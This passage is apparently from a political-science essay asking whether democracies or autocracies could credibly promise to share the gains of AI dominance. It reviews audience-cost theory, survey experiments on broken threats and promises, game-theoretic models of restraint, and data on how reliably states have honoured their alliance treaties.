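Defenders of audience costs have a good answer to some of this. In *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001), Schultz argued that the more severely voters would punish a leader for bluffing, the less often anyone will see it happen. If voters were certain to sack a leader who bluffed, no sensible leader would bluff, and historians would find no sackings, just as they would if voters didn't care. Washington Monthly's *Are Threats More Credible When They Come From Democracies* (2012) describes the same difficulty, that much of the theory concerns moves leaders decide not to make.

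Snyder and Borghard partly accept the point. They argue that a leader who doesn't risk punishment sends no signal, so under the theory, some leaders must take that risk, and some of them will fail in public. Suez was one such failure, and it went unpunished, but that doesn't rule out a penalty that deterred other leaders from trying.

Gartzke, who also found democracies less reliable as allies, wrote *Still Looking for Audience Costs* with Lupu. They doubt the theory but think case studies are a poor way to refute it. A leader who means to trap himself with a public statement has good reason not to record that intention, because the public might not punish him for breaking his word if it found out. Historians therefore learn little from finding no such record. Gartzke and Lupu would rather test the theory's assumptions, above all whether citizens know enough about a crisis to notice a broken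 commitment.

### Threats that were missing from the data

*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, found two faults in the statistical studies that seemed to show democracies make more credible threats. The standard data sets contain few threats of any kind, since a patrol boat seizing a trawler can count as a military dispute even if neither government demanded anything. They also measure the wrong outcome. Schultz, for instance, recorded whether the target responded with force, which counts a government that ignored a demand the same as one that gave in.

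Downes and Sechser instead used data collected to study coercive threats, which Sechser had assembled in *Militarized Compellent Threats*. The data cover 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and backed the demand with a threat of force. Democracies were no more successful than other states in these cases.

The result removes much of the statistical support for a democratic advantage in making demands, but a government can believe a threat and still refuse to comply. Snyder and Borghard suggest that this happened when Saddam Hussein declined to give up power in 2003 and when Slobodan Milosevic rejected the terms offered on Kosovo at Rambouillet, because complying would have meant giving up too much. If democracies tend to make larger demands, their threats could be more credible without working more often. The data also do not cover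 deterrence, in which one state warns another not to act. Schultz found that support from opposition parties helped deterrence.

### Autocrats with colleagues to fear

Comparisons between democracies and autocracies also lump together very different autocracies. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argues that scholars have underestimated how vulnerable many autocrats are at home. Her conditions are that a domestic group can and will coordinate to punish the leader, that it views backing down negatively, and that foreigners can see that punishment is possible. Voters meet these conditions in a democracy, but a politburo or a group of generals can too, if the country is stable enough for outsiders to tell who could remove the leader.

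Autocrats can also lose office over foreign policy, and Khrushchev is the standard example. His Soviet colleagues deposed him in 1964, two years after he withdrew the missiles from Cuba, and they held his handling of foreign policy against him. A personal dictator who controls the security services and chooses every senior official has much less to fear. Weeks separated such rulers from other autocrats and found that most autocracies signalled resolve about as well as democracies.

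*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates the size of audience costs for each country instead of using democracy as a stand-in for them. Regime type still matters in the results, but so do a free press, the rules for appointing and removing the executive, and a history of rivalry with the other state. That history may make a promise to a rival less credible. If voters are angrier when their government backs down against an old enemy, they may well be more forgiving when it breaks a promise to that enemy.

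On Weeks's argument, the credibility of a Chinese promise depends less on the absence of elections than on whether anybody in the Communist Party leadership could remove Xi Jinping for breaking his word, and whether Washington could tell. But even an elite that could credibly threaten to remove him might not do so to protect foreigners. If a few hundred senior officials divided the proceeds of a broken sharing promise, each would gain far more than a voter would if the same proceeds were split among 200 million. In such a regime, q might be high while A for this breach was close to zero.

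### The ruler who will still be there

A ruler who expects to stay in power for a long time may also have more reason than an elected leader to keep a promise. Suppose cooperation with other states is worth 10 units a year to whoever is in office, and breaking a promise ends the cooperation but brings in 40 units at once. Breaking it would lose 200 units for a ruler who expects to stay for 20 years but only 20 for a president with two years left, so only the president would gain by it. Mancur Olson made a related argument about domestic rule in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993): a ruler who expects to last has an interest in the prosperity he will later tax, whereas one who may be gone next year does better by seizing what he can.

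A ruling party can extend this time horizon beyond one leader's life. It remains responsible for its earlier promises and cannot blame them on a defeated predecessor. Trump's time in office has a fixed end, while Xi's has had none since China abolished presidential term limits in 2018. On this reasoning, Xi's half of their mutual guarantee could last longer.

But if the ruler can count on 20 more years because nobody can remove him, nobody can punish him for reneging either, so a high F comes with a low q. A democracy can also have a longer horizon than its president, if his party wants to win the next election and can restrain him. And the ruler has reason to be patient only if he still has something to gain from other states. If dominance cuts the value of their cooperation to 1 unit a year, 20 years of it are worth only 20, and he takes the 40 too.

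### From threats to promises

Snyder and Borghard study only threats and note that audience-cost theory generally treats promises differently. There is much less evidence on assurances than on threats. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that scholars have only recently begun to give assurances proper attention.

Some of the sceptics' findings should matter less for a sharing promise. Leaders keep threats vague because they don't yet know how far an opponent will go, and vagueness helps them avoid an unnecessary war. A government that promises $10 billion a year has less need to be vague. A crisis also leaves little time for a legislature or court to act, whereas years may pass between a sharing promise and the first temptation to break it. In that time a legislature can write the promise into law, and foreign governments can study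 that law carefully.

A democracy's promises also look less credible than its threats because national pride gives voters a reason to want a threat carried out but little reason to keep sending money abroad. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, but he kept the promise secret so that allies would not think him an unreliable protector. The United States removed the missiles in 1963 even though no public pledge held him to it, but they were obsolete, so it gave up little by doing so.

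A leader who wants to break a promise needs an excuse, and advanced AI would provide many. Snyder and Borghard describe survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which Americans were far more forgiving of a president who backed down from a threat if he cited new information. A president who wanted to end foreign access to American models could say that the latest one had turned out to be too dangerous to share. That might be true, and voters and foreign governments would find it hard to tell.

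## The case that dominance defeats any promise

Suppose that a democratic leader who broke a promise would face penalties at home and abroad totaling 30 units, and an autocrat would face 10. If breaking the promise gains either leader 5, both keep it. If it gains 20, only the democrat does, and if it gains 100, neither does. With these invented figures, regime type matters only when the gain is between 10 and 30. A state that came to dominate through AI could gain far more than that by breaking its promise. On this view, other governments should worry less about whether a state holds elections than about how far the balance of power will shift.

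Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the problem in the most detail, although they write about the United States and don't compare it with autocracies. They ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI dominance to threaten their survival. This promise is narrower than a promise to share money or access. The United States would have a selfish reason to make it, because a government that expects to be trampled may start a war to stop the United States from building the technology.

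### A bigger prize and different people

A promise made today has to hold in a future where the leader is far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. How the leader behaves now is weak evidence of how it will behave then, because other states can still hurt it now. Penalties may also deter it less, because a sum that looks ruinous today could become trivial if AI makes the economy grow enormously. As in the earlier table, G rises and F falls.

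Growth on that scale would make some promises easier to keep, though. A pledge of $100 billion a year would cost a $30 trillion economy about 0.3% of its output, but an economy ten times larger only 0.03%. A dominant state might keep paying simply because the amount would be so small relative to its output. But as its power grew, it would give up more by keeping a promise to share a fixed percentage of its wealth or to leave its rivals alone, so the power shift problem is much worse for those promises.

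The people in charge may also change, or may want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*, because game theorists call a government's hidden aims its "type". No official has ever held this kind of power, so even a long record of restraint offers limited reassurance. Elections add to the problem because they bring in new decision-makers every few years, but a ruler who stays for decades can change his aims too.

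Their model includes a limit on how much of this risk a rival will bear. It will leave the leader alone only if

p ≤ c/V

where p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it dominates, c is the cost to the rival of a preventive war, and V is the rival's loss if the leader tramples it. If war would cost the rival 20 and trampling would cost it 100, it attacks once p exceeds 20%, even if it fully believes the present government.

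This limit matters only when an aggressive government could gain more by reneging than the penalty would take away. A larger penalty would stop such a government, whether it had always been aggressive or had only just become so. If laws and institutions can impose a penalty that large, that is a reason to prefer them to personal assurances such as Trump's to Xi.

### Why an expensive gesture proves little

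A government can try to prove its good intentions by spending money it can't recover, whatever it does later. These *sunk costs* can make a threat more believable, since mobilising an army is expensive and a state that doesn't intend to fight has less reason to pay for it. Patell and Guest show that sunk costs don't make a promise of restraint more believable.

In their model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The leader makes a gesture, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader becomes dominant and chooses whether to trample the rival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that war leaves each side 20 worse off and that trampling is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one.

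A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 120, because it avoids the same war and also gains 100 later. The aggressive leader can therefore copy any gesture a restrained leader would make, so the rival learns nothing from seeing one. Spending that continues for years has the same weakness if the leader must keep spending regardless of how it behaves.

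A leader *ties its hands* when it arranges to face a penalty only if it breaks its word, for example by making a public pledge that voters would punish it for abandoning. A restrained leader can accept any penalty of this kind, since it doesn't expect to incur it. An aggressive leader's response depends on the size of the penalty.

| Penalty for trampling | What an aggressive leader does |
|---|---|
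| 50 | Makes the promise, waits, then tramples its rival for a net gain of 50 |
| 120 | Makes the promise and keeps it, because trampling would now lose it 20 |
| 150, if it also expects to lose 30 by leaving its dominance unused | Refuses to promise and accepts a war now, which costs it only 20 |

With a penalty of 120, the rival still doesn't know which kind of leader it faces, but this doesn't matter because both kinds will hold back. The promise separates restrained leaders from aggressive ones only in the last row, which requires a government so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight at once than promise not to exploit it. Tying hands is therefore useful mainly because it changes what an aggressive leader will do, which requires a penalty at least as large as the gain from trampling.

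It is hard to see who would impose such a large penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit, and they think a dominant state may no longer need the governments that would otherwise punish it. Losing office could be a large enough penalty, as in the earlier table, but only if those same voters chose to impose it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider stronger war-powers laws and measures that don't depend on voters, such as escrow and technical limits on AI systems.

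### What a dominant state would still need from others

Other countries can punish the United States today because it needs things from them. They already have a small share of the computing power behind AI. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, says that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China had 15%. He says the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to gain an advantage in at least one part of the industry, such as chips, energy or data centres, so that they depend less on the United States and China.

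Allies' best leverage is probably chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. AI is unlikely to replace either company soon, even if it designs better chips and machines. James Fearon similarly argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before anyone can use it. But a leader with a large stock of chips could keep working during an embargo while it built its own supply.

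Countries that host military bases have some leverage, though less than it may seem. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the United States invaded from Kuwait instead. Long-range drones could replace some bases, and a state that coerces others by cyberattack may need none. But ships, aircraft and radars near a distant rival's coast will still need fuel, repairs and somewhere to operate from.

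Access to foreign markets could lose its value to the leading country if its own economy grew fast enough. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay from the AI research organisation Forethought, argues that accelerating growth could leave the leader producing more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to get there. The essay adds that the leader could do so without acting aggressively or breaking international norms. A leader might therefore keep the literal terms of a promise of restraint and still come to dominate everyone else. It would still need minerals and energy, and mines take time to open even with AI, so countries that export scarce materials would keep some leverage for longer than those that only buy the leader's products.

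Foreign lenders matter most while the leading state is still borrowing to build data centres and power stations. Once AI raises its tax revenue, the state can do without many of them. AI can't replace other governments' votes in international institutions, but a dominant state may stop caring about their approval, and the United States can already veto resolutions in the UN Security Council.

Allies would have to use this leverage before the leader replaced what they supply. They would also have to act together, because the leader could retaliate against a lone ally by cutting off its access to AI. For a few years, then, a sharing promise to the Netherlands or Taiwan may be more credible than the same promise to Kenya, whether a democracy or an autocracy makes it.

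### Why a weak promise might still keep the peace

So far the argument has assumed that everyone expects the leader to dominate. Patell and Guest think that a real adversary would be unsure whether AI can give one state decisive power, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to trample others. If a rival puts these chances at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, multiplying them gives a 24% risk, slightly above the 20% at which the rival would attack in the earlier example. A pledge that lowered the last figure only to 0.6 would cut the risk to 18% and prevent the war. If American dominance were certain, the pledge would have to lower that figure to 0.2.

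A rival with these beliefs still thinks that a dominant United States would probably trample it. It holds back from war largely because it doubts that the United States will become dominant. This is a good reply to the claim that promises of restraint can't prevent a war, but it doesn't make the promise fully credible.

There is some evidence that Chinese leaders have such doubts. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical of large language models than their American counterparts. Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in February 2026 that most reports described Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. IAPS also expects China to watch American progress closely, so these doubts could shrink quickly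 if the United States seemed to be gaining a decisive lead.

Fearon thinks nuclear weapons make a decisive military advantage unlikely in any case. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To disarm a large nuclear power, the country leading in AI would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, in an operation it could never test realistically. Even excellent missile defences might not stop bombs smuggled into the country.

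If he is right, China could still punish an attempt to trample it, so F would stay very large for the promise Beijing cares about most. Nuclear weapons would be much less useful for collecting unpaid transfers or restoring access to an AI model, and most countries have none. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that leaders act on what they believe. A mistaken fear of losing the nuclear deterrent could still lead to war.

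The leader's advantage may also be temporary. The leader would then have to keep its promise only until others caught up, and if it expected this, it would have a reason to protect its reputation, as Ikenberry's victorious states did. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Each step would let other states see how the leader used a new capability before it gained the next, which is better evidence than its conduct when it was weak. He still thinks the United States and China trust each other too little for promises of restraint to work alone, and sees such promises as a baseline for further measures. Segal warns that if advanced AI systems can speed up the development of their successors, the middle powers may never catch up.

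Even a permanently dominant state would lose something by breaking its word. Patell and Guest suggest that ruling a resentful world by force could be much less attractive than growing rich and sharing in the world's prosperity. They think this cost is real but probably too small by itself to make a promise credible.

### Checking instead of trusting

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a public promise can change a state's incentives when the stakes are modest, but that "no realistic commitment between states" can do so when survival is at stake. They would rather let states check each other's behaviour.

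Katzke and Futerman propose a pledge not to build superintelligence, and they describe the choice facing states as a *trust dilemma*. In their example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore prefers to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, so even imperfect inspections could be enough. Katzke and Futerman think inspections are feasible because building superintelligence would need enormous data centres that other states could see from outside.

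Inspections work in this setting because a state that catches the other cheating can start racing too. Once one state dominates, the other may detect a breach but have no useful response. Verification could therefore support a bargain made in small steps before dominance, but it can't replace trust in a promise that must be kept afterwards.

Katzke and Futerman disagree with Patell and Guest partly because they start from different assumptions. Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, whereas Patell and Guest think promises become useful when governments are unsure. If Katzke and Futerman's assumptions hold, a democracy's promise has a further weakness. They point out that the few people controlling a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of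 their own country. This could free them from the voters, legislators and judges whose power was the reason to trust a democracy more.

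## Do voters punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign states?

Even if voters in a dominant state could still remove their leader, they might not want to remove one for breaking a promise to foreigners. Leaders rarely break promises when they expect to be punished for it, which leaves few past cases to study, so political scientists run survey experiments. They show randomly chosen groups different versions of an invented story and compare how each group rates the leader. Most of these experiments concern A, the domestic penalty in the inequality, and a few concern F, the foreign penalty. None of those described here is about AI, and the best-known ones are about threats of war.

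### Empty threats

Most later experiments build on the one in Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). A nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults read that one country had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In half of the stories the American president stayed out, and in the other half he threatened the invader and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded either way. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) reports that 33% disapproved of the president who stayed out and 49% of the one who made an empty threat, a penalty of 16 percentage points. The penalty grew when the president escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active citizens.

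The prospect of punishment by voters deters leaders only if they expect it. Tomz and three students therefore gave 47 British members of parliament almost the same story, this time about a prime minister. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most British voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. With so few participants, the true gap could be from 19 to 66 points, but even a 19-point gap suggests that politicians take the risk seriously.

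Some of Tomz's 16 points may reflect dislike of the threat itself rather than of backing down. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, point out that people who dislike threats of war will disapprove as soon as the president makes one, whatever he does next. They call this a belligerence cost and separate it from the cost of inconsistency. If, for example, 6 of the 16 points came from dislike of threats, only 10 would measure punishment for backing down. They conclude that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency.

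A promise to share AI dominance threatens nobody, so a leader who breaks it faces only the penalty for inconsistency, which is the smaller part of the total penalty. Some voters may also oppose the promise from the start as a giveaway and be glad if the president breaks it.

The reason people punish inconsistency also matters. Tomz found preliminary evidence that they worry about the country's reputation. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes later research, co-authored by Nicholas Sambanis, in which people cared more about whether the leader seemed competent. A president who abandons a threat looks as though he misjudged his opponent, but he might look shrewd if he persuades other countries to accept American dominance and then keeps the money he promised to share.

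A leader compares the penalty for breaking his word with the penalty for keeping it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticise Tomz's experiment for not measuring how voters would react if the president carried out his threat and went to war. If he would lose 16 points of approval by backing down and 20 by fighting, he would back down. For a sharing promise, the relevant comparison is between how voters react to a president who stops paying and to one who keeps paying.

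### Promises to stay out of a war

In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested both threats and promises. Their scenario again begins with an invasion. The president says either that the United States will stay out or that it will send troops if the attack continues, and then he keeps his word or breaks it. In some versions, he explains breaking it by citing new information about American interests, and military experts agree with him.

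| What the president said | What he did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| The US will send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US will send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| The US will send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

Levy and colleagues measure the penalty by comparing the popularity of presidents who took the same action after making different commitments. Among presidents who sent troops, the one who had promised to stay out was 12 points less popular than the one who had threatened to go in. Among those who stayed out, the one who had threatened to go in was 22 points less popular. People punished presidents for breaking a promise to stay out, but only about half as much as for abandoning a threat.

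A president who has promised to stay out has 51% approval if he keeps the promise and 41% if he breaks it. If he can cite new information, breaking it doesn't lower his approval.

When the president broke his promise to stay out, the share of respondents who thought other countries would doubt future American promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as after an empty threat. The share who thought him incompetent rose by only 8 points. Many people apparently saw that he had made American promises less believable but approved of him anyway.

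Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", whereas the threat specified what would trigger American action. If so, voters might punish a leader more for breaking a sharing promise that named a sum and a date than for breaking a general pledge of restraint.

The broken promise in this story also differs from the one that other states fear with AI. The president broke his word so that he could defend a country under attack, and the state that might have relied on his promise was the aggressor. Voters could be harsher on a president who used AI dominance to bully a country that had trusted him. But they could also be more lenient, because reneging on a promise to share AI would bring them money, and breaking the promise in the story did not.

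Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. Levy and colleagues recruited their 2,226 respondents in 2014 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 86% of them were under 44, compared with 44% of American adults. Kai Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017) also found that people punish a leader who breaks a commitment to peace. But when Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues in the summer of 2021, they again found a penalty for an empty threat but none for a broken promise. In *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), they suggest that scholars may have exaggerated the importance of inconsistency, or that it matters only at certain times and in certain contexts.

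The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is therefore probably between zero and a dozen points. Ten points could decide a close election, but these surveys measure approval right after people read the story, and the next election might be three years away.

### Trade agreements

Trade agreements are closer to a sharing promise because they affect people's incomes, and many voters already have a view on them. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) used a survey experiment to separate people's reaction to a broken trade agreement from their reaction to the trade policy itself. Respondents who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little when they learned that their leader had broken an agreement. The news affected only people with no opinion on trade.

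This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that voters will enforce a sharing promise. A voter who wants tariffs gets what he wants when the president breaks the agreement, and a voter who wants free trade would have objected to the tariffs anyway, so both can judge the president without considering the promise. Most people have no firm opinion yet about sharing the benefits of AI, so a breach soon after the promise might lose a president some support. But the temptation to renege will come later, when the payments are large and the parties have argued about them for years.

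People may even welcome inconsistency when money is at stake. In Casler and Clark's *Trade Rage* (2021), a president threatens to impose tariffs on China, Canada or an unnamed country and then either follows through or backs down. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down, apparently because they disliked the tariffs more than an empty threat.

In *Trade Policy is Back in the News*, written before the 2020 election, Alexandra Guisinger observes that protectionist politicians who broke trade promises to their own voters also lost little support at the polls. She thinks this was arguably because the North American Free Trade Agreement received little attention after it passed. If American voters overlook broken promises about their own jobs, they may also overlook a late payment to Kenya. That would lower q, the chance of punishment, as well as A.

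### Party loyalty and easy excuses

Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested whether a president's own supporters forgive him for making a threat and backing down. They ran the study during the presidential transition of 2016, using stories in which Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president did so. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. This supports the audience-cost theory, since few presidents have divided Americans as sharply.

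But the penalty shrank when Trump or Obama said that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted his explanation. A president who broke a sharing promise could offer the same justification more convincingly, because keeping the money would benefit Americans, at least at first. He would not need secret intelligence or the agreement of military experts to make this case.

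Party loyalty could also matter more for a sharing promise than for a threat. Guisinger argues that Americans now tend to take their views on trade from their party, which makes it hard for them to hold a president to account on trade. The experiment on Trump used an invented crisis, so neither party had spent years shaping its voters' views on it. If one party campaigned against payments to foreigners, its voters would probably welcome an end to them. A president from that party who stopped the payments would then face punishment mainly from people who were never going to vote for him.

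### Would voters mind a breach that made them richer?

In none of these experiments do the researchers tell people that they will gain financially if the president breaks his word. Polls on foreign aid give some idea of how Americans feel about sending money abroad. In early 2025, KFF, an American health-policy organisation, found that 58% of respondents thought the United States spent too much on foreign aid. On average, they guessed that aid took 26% of the federal budget. Once they learned that the real figure was about 1%, the share who thought it was too much fell to 34%.

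Public support also depends on the kind of aid. In a Pew Research Center survey that spring, around eight in ten Americans wanted their country to send medicine, food and clothing to developing countries, while around six in ten supported aid for economic development. A promise to provide AI for diagnosing disease might therefore be easier to keep than a promise of cash, even if both cost the same. Neither poll asked about helping a rival such as China, which would surely be less popular.

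A simple example combines these polls with Chaudoin's result. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 45 want to end the payments, 35 want to continue them and 20 have no view. Only the 20 with no view care about the promise itself, and half of them object when the president breaks it. The breach then pleases 45 voters and angers 45, so A is roughly zero. If better information led 10 voters to switch from opposing the payments to supporting them, the breach would please 35 and anger 55. On these assumptions, a president who wanted to bind his successors would do better to build public support for the payments than to make the promise more solemn.

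The analogy with aid is imperfect because aid is usually a gift, whereas a leader who promises to share AI's benefits promises other states payment for accepting American dominance. Some voters who dislike gifts believe in paying debts. Voters might also be more generous if AI had already made them much richer. But if AI had also taken many of their jobs, they might want every available dollar spent at home. We can't tell from 2025 aid polls which reaction would prevail.

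### What foreigners conclude

Other countries might punish a breach even if voters at home don't. In a May 2024 experiment, 1,515 American adults read a scenario set in the future in which either China or Japan had announced a military build-up in East Asia. Half of each group also read that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Everyone then rated how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4.

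News of the broken commitment lowered respondents' belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points and in Japan's by 0.16. This experiment isolates the effect of a broken promise better than earlier work did, because the military build-up was the same whether or not respondents learned of the earlier commitment. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, by contrast, China also behaved more aggressively in the version where it had broken its word. They found a drop of about 0.30 on a five-point scale, which did not vary significantly with China's power.

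Loss of belief is only part of F, however. The 2024 experiment also asked whether people supported the change in policy, would work with the country's government, and trusted its government and citizens. These four questions gave eight results across the two countries. Only three showed a significant loss, and people remained willing to cooperate with both governments. A dominant state could probably tolerate foreigners doubting its promises if they were still willing to cooperate with it.

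The difference between China and Japan suggests that people forgive an ally's broken promise more readily than a rival's. If the United States broke a promise to China, the Japanese and German publics might therefore mind less than the Chinese public. But they would be bystanders, as the American respondents were in the experiment, and they might feel differently if the promise had been made to them.

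Only one of these experiments directly compares how foreigners see democracies and dictatorships. Takei, Moon and Imada (*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, 2026) asked 1,404 American adults to imagine that in 2035 an unnamed country is in dispute with the United States over an American base in a neighbouring country. The unnamed country's leader either makes no threat or threatens to remove the base by force, and he does not attack in either case. Respondents then judged whether the leader's people would approve of him.

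They expected an elected leader to lose 27.1 points of approval after making an empty threat, and a dictator to lose 30.0 points. The difference is not statistically significant, and the published result implies a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The elected leader's true penalty could therefore be about 7 points larger than the dictator's, but it is unlikely to be much larger than that.

Approval doesn't measure people's power to remove a leader. Respondents may think that a dictator's subjects would be just as angry but could do less about it, which would mean a similar A and a lower q in the inequality. If so, they should still have found the democracy's threats more credible. Takei and colleagues also asked respondents how likely an attack was, before telling them how the crisis ended. A threat raised the expected chance of an attack by 21.8 points when it came from a democracy and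 by 23.7 when it came from a dictatorship, again with no significant difference.

British politicians were also divided on this. When Tomz asked members of parliament which leader would be more likely to lose power after backing down in a military confrontation, 46% chose the democratic leader, 32% the dictator, and 22% saw no real difference. Some thought a dictator depends on looking strong and has nobody to share the blame with. Others pointed out that a dictator who loses power may be killed, while a prime minister can retire.

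The first two reasons do not apply well to a promise to share. A dictator who stops paying foreigners doesn't look weak, and he has less need of someone to blame for a decision that enriches his own country. So the finding that dictators are punished as much as democratic leaders for empty threats gives little reason to think they would be punished as much for breaking a promise to share. The evidence that voters in democracies would punish their leaders for this is also weak, as the experiments on trade show.

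### An experiment on sharing AI

Researchers could test this directly by adapting Levy and colleagues' design. American voters would read that the United States has become dominant in AI, and that a president's proposal to share the benefits would cost each household $1,000 a year. Each voter would then read one of three endings. The approval figures here are invented.

| Ending | Approval |
|---|---|
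| The president never promised to share and keeps the gains | 55% |
| He promised to share and keeps the gains | 45% |
| He promised to share and does so | 40% |

With these results, the usual comparison would show a 10-point penalty for inconsistency, since 55% approve of the president who never promised. But a president who has already promised gains 5 points by reneging, because sharing is even less popular. A study would have to include the third ending to detect this.

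The story should also vary how much the United States still needs from abroad, with one version in which it depends on foreign chips and markets and another in which it can do without them. If voters punish reneging about equally in both, they care about keeping their country's word for its own sake. If the punishment disappears in the second version, they care only about what foreign trust can bring.

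With three endings in two versions, the survey would have six groups. Researchers would need about 780 people in each group, or roughly 4,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the penalty. Further surveys could replace the payment with access to AI models or a promise of restraint, change the recipient from an ally to China, or have the president claim that the technology has become too dangerous to share. They should also compare a spoken promise with a law that both parties supported.

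A companion survey in countries such as Japan, Germany and Kenya would ask whether people believe the promise. It would vary whether the dominant state is a democracy or a dictatorship, and whether a law backs the promise. Respondents should estimate the chance that the state will still be sharing ten years after it becomes dominant. Their estimates would reflect all their beliefs about the leader's incentives, including whether anyone could remove him, which a question about approval would not capture. Foreign policy officials should answer the same questions, since they would decide whether to accept the deal.

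People may be more honourable in a questionnaire than when they stand to lose money, so a smaller experiment should use real payments. Each group would elect a leader who promises to share a bonus with participants in another country in return for work. Once the work was done, the leader could keep the whole bonus for his own group. The group would then vote on whether to re-elect him, knowing they would have no further dealings with any foreigner.

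## Do democracies honour their alliances more often?

Surveys record how people say they would react to a broken promise, while the history of military alliances shows what governments did when a promise to another state became hard to keep. Researchers have collected the alliance treaties signed since 1815. If democracies are more faithful than other states, the difference should appear in how often they honoured these treaties. Whether it appears depends a good deal on which promises the researchers count.

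### What counts as a kept promise

To measure reliability, researchers start with a list of wars and identify participants that had allies at the time. They then check whether each war met the conditions under which the alliance treaty's obligations apply, known as the *casus foederis*. If it did, they compare what the ally did with what it had promised. An ally that promised to fight counts as reliable only if it fights on its partner's side, while one that promised neutrality may either stay out or join its partner. Fighting against a partner counts as a violation under any kind of treaty.

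The first statistical studies measured only whether allies joined a partner's war. Sabrosky (1980), in *Interstate Alliances*, found that they seldom did. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives Sabrosky's figure as 27% in one place and 20% in another, and says Siverson and King found 23%, also in 1980.

In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected that many treaties apply only in specific circumstances, so an ally that stayed out of a war had often broken no promise. They left out treaties that promised only consultation or neutrality, and wars that the other treaties did not cover. They found that states kept 74.5% of the remaining commitments between 1816 and 1944.

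*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) applied similar rules to the years up to 2003, and the rate fell to 50%. The Cato Institute (2023) cites a recent study, almost certainly this one, that found a rate of 66% before the Second World War and 22% after it. Those figures fit an overall rate of 50% if a little under two thirds of the cases came before the war.

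| Count | Period | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% (or 20%) |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| The same, before the Second World War | | 66% |
| The same, after it | | 22% |

Storm's figures for defence pacts alone allow a rough check. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain 102 tests of such pacts, 59 of them before 1945. Storm's rate of 41.18% means that allies kept their promises in 42 of the 102. Storm also gives a rate of 13.95%, which matches 6 of the 43 later tests. Allies therefore kept their promises in 36 of the 59 earlier tests, or 61%, so the fall is just as steep.

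This does not mean that democracies became far less honest. Pacts among Arab states supply more than a third of the later cases, and the Six Day War of 1967 alone supplies six, because the data count every alliance that a war activates. By Storm's count, war also tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% of those active before 1945. An alliance that deters every attacker never enters the data, which is probably why NATO doesn't appear in them.

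The American record shows how much the results depend on coding. Storm finds five cases after 1945 in which a war triggered a US commitment to defend an ally, and the dataset lists all five as violations. Two are from the 1969 Football War between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend under the same two treaties.

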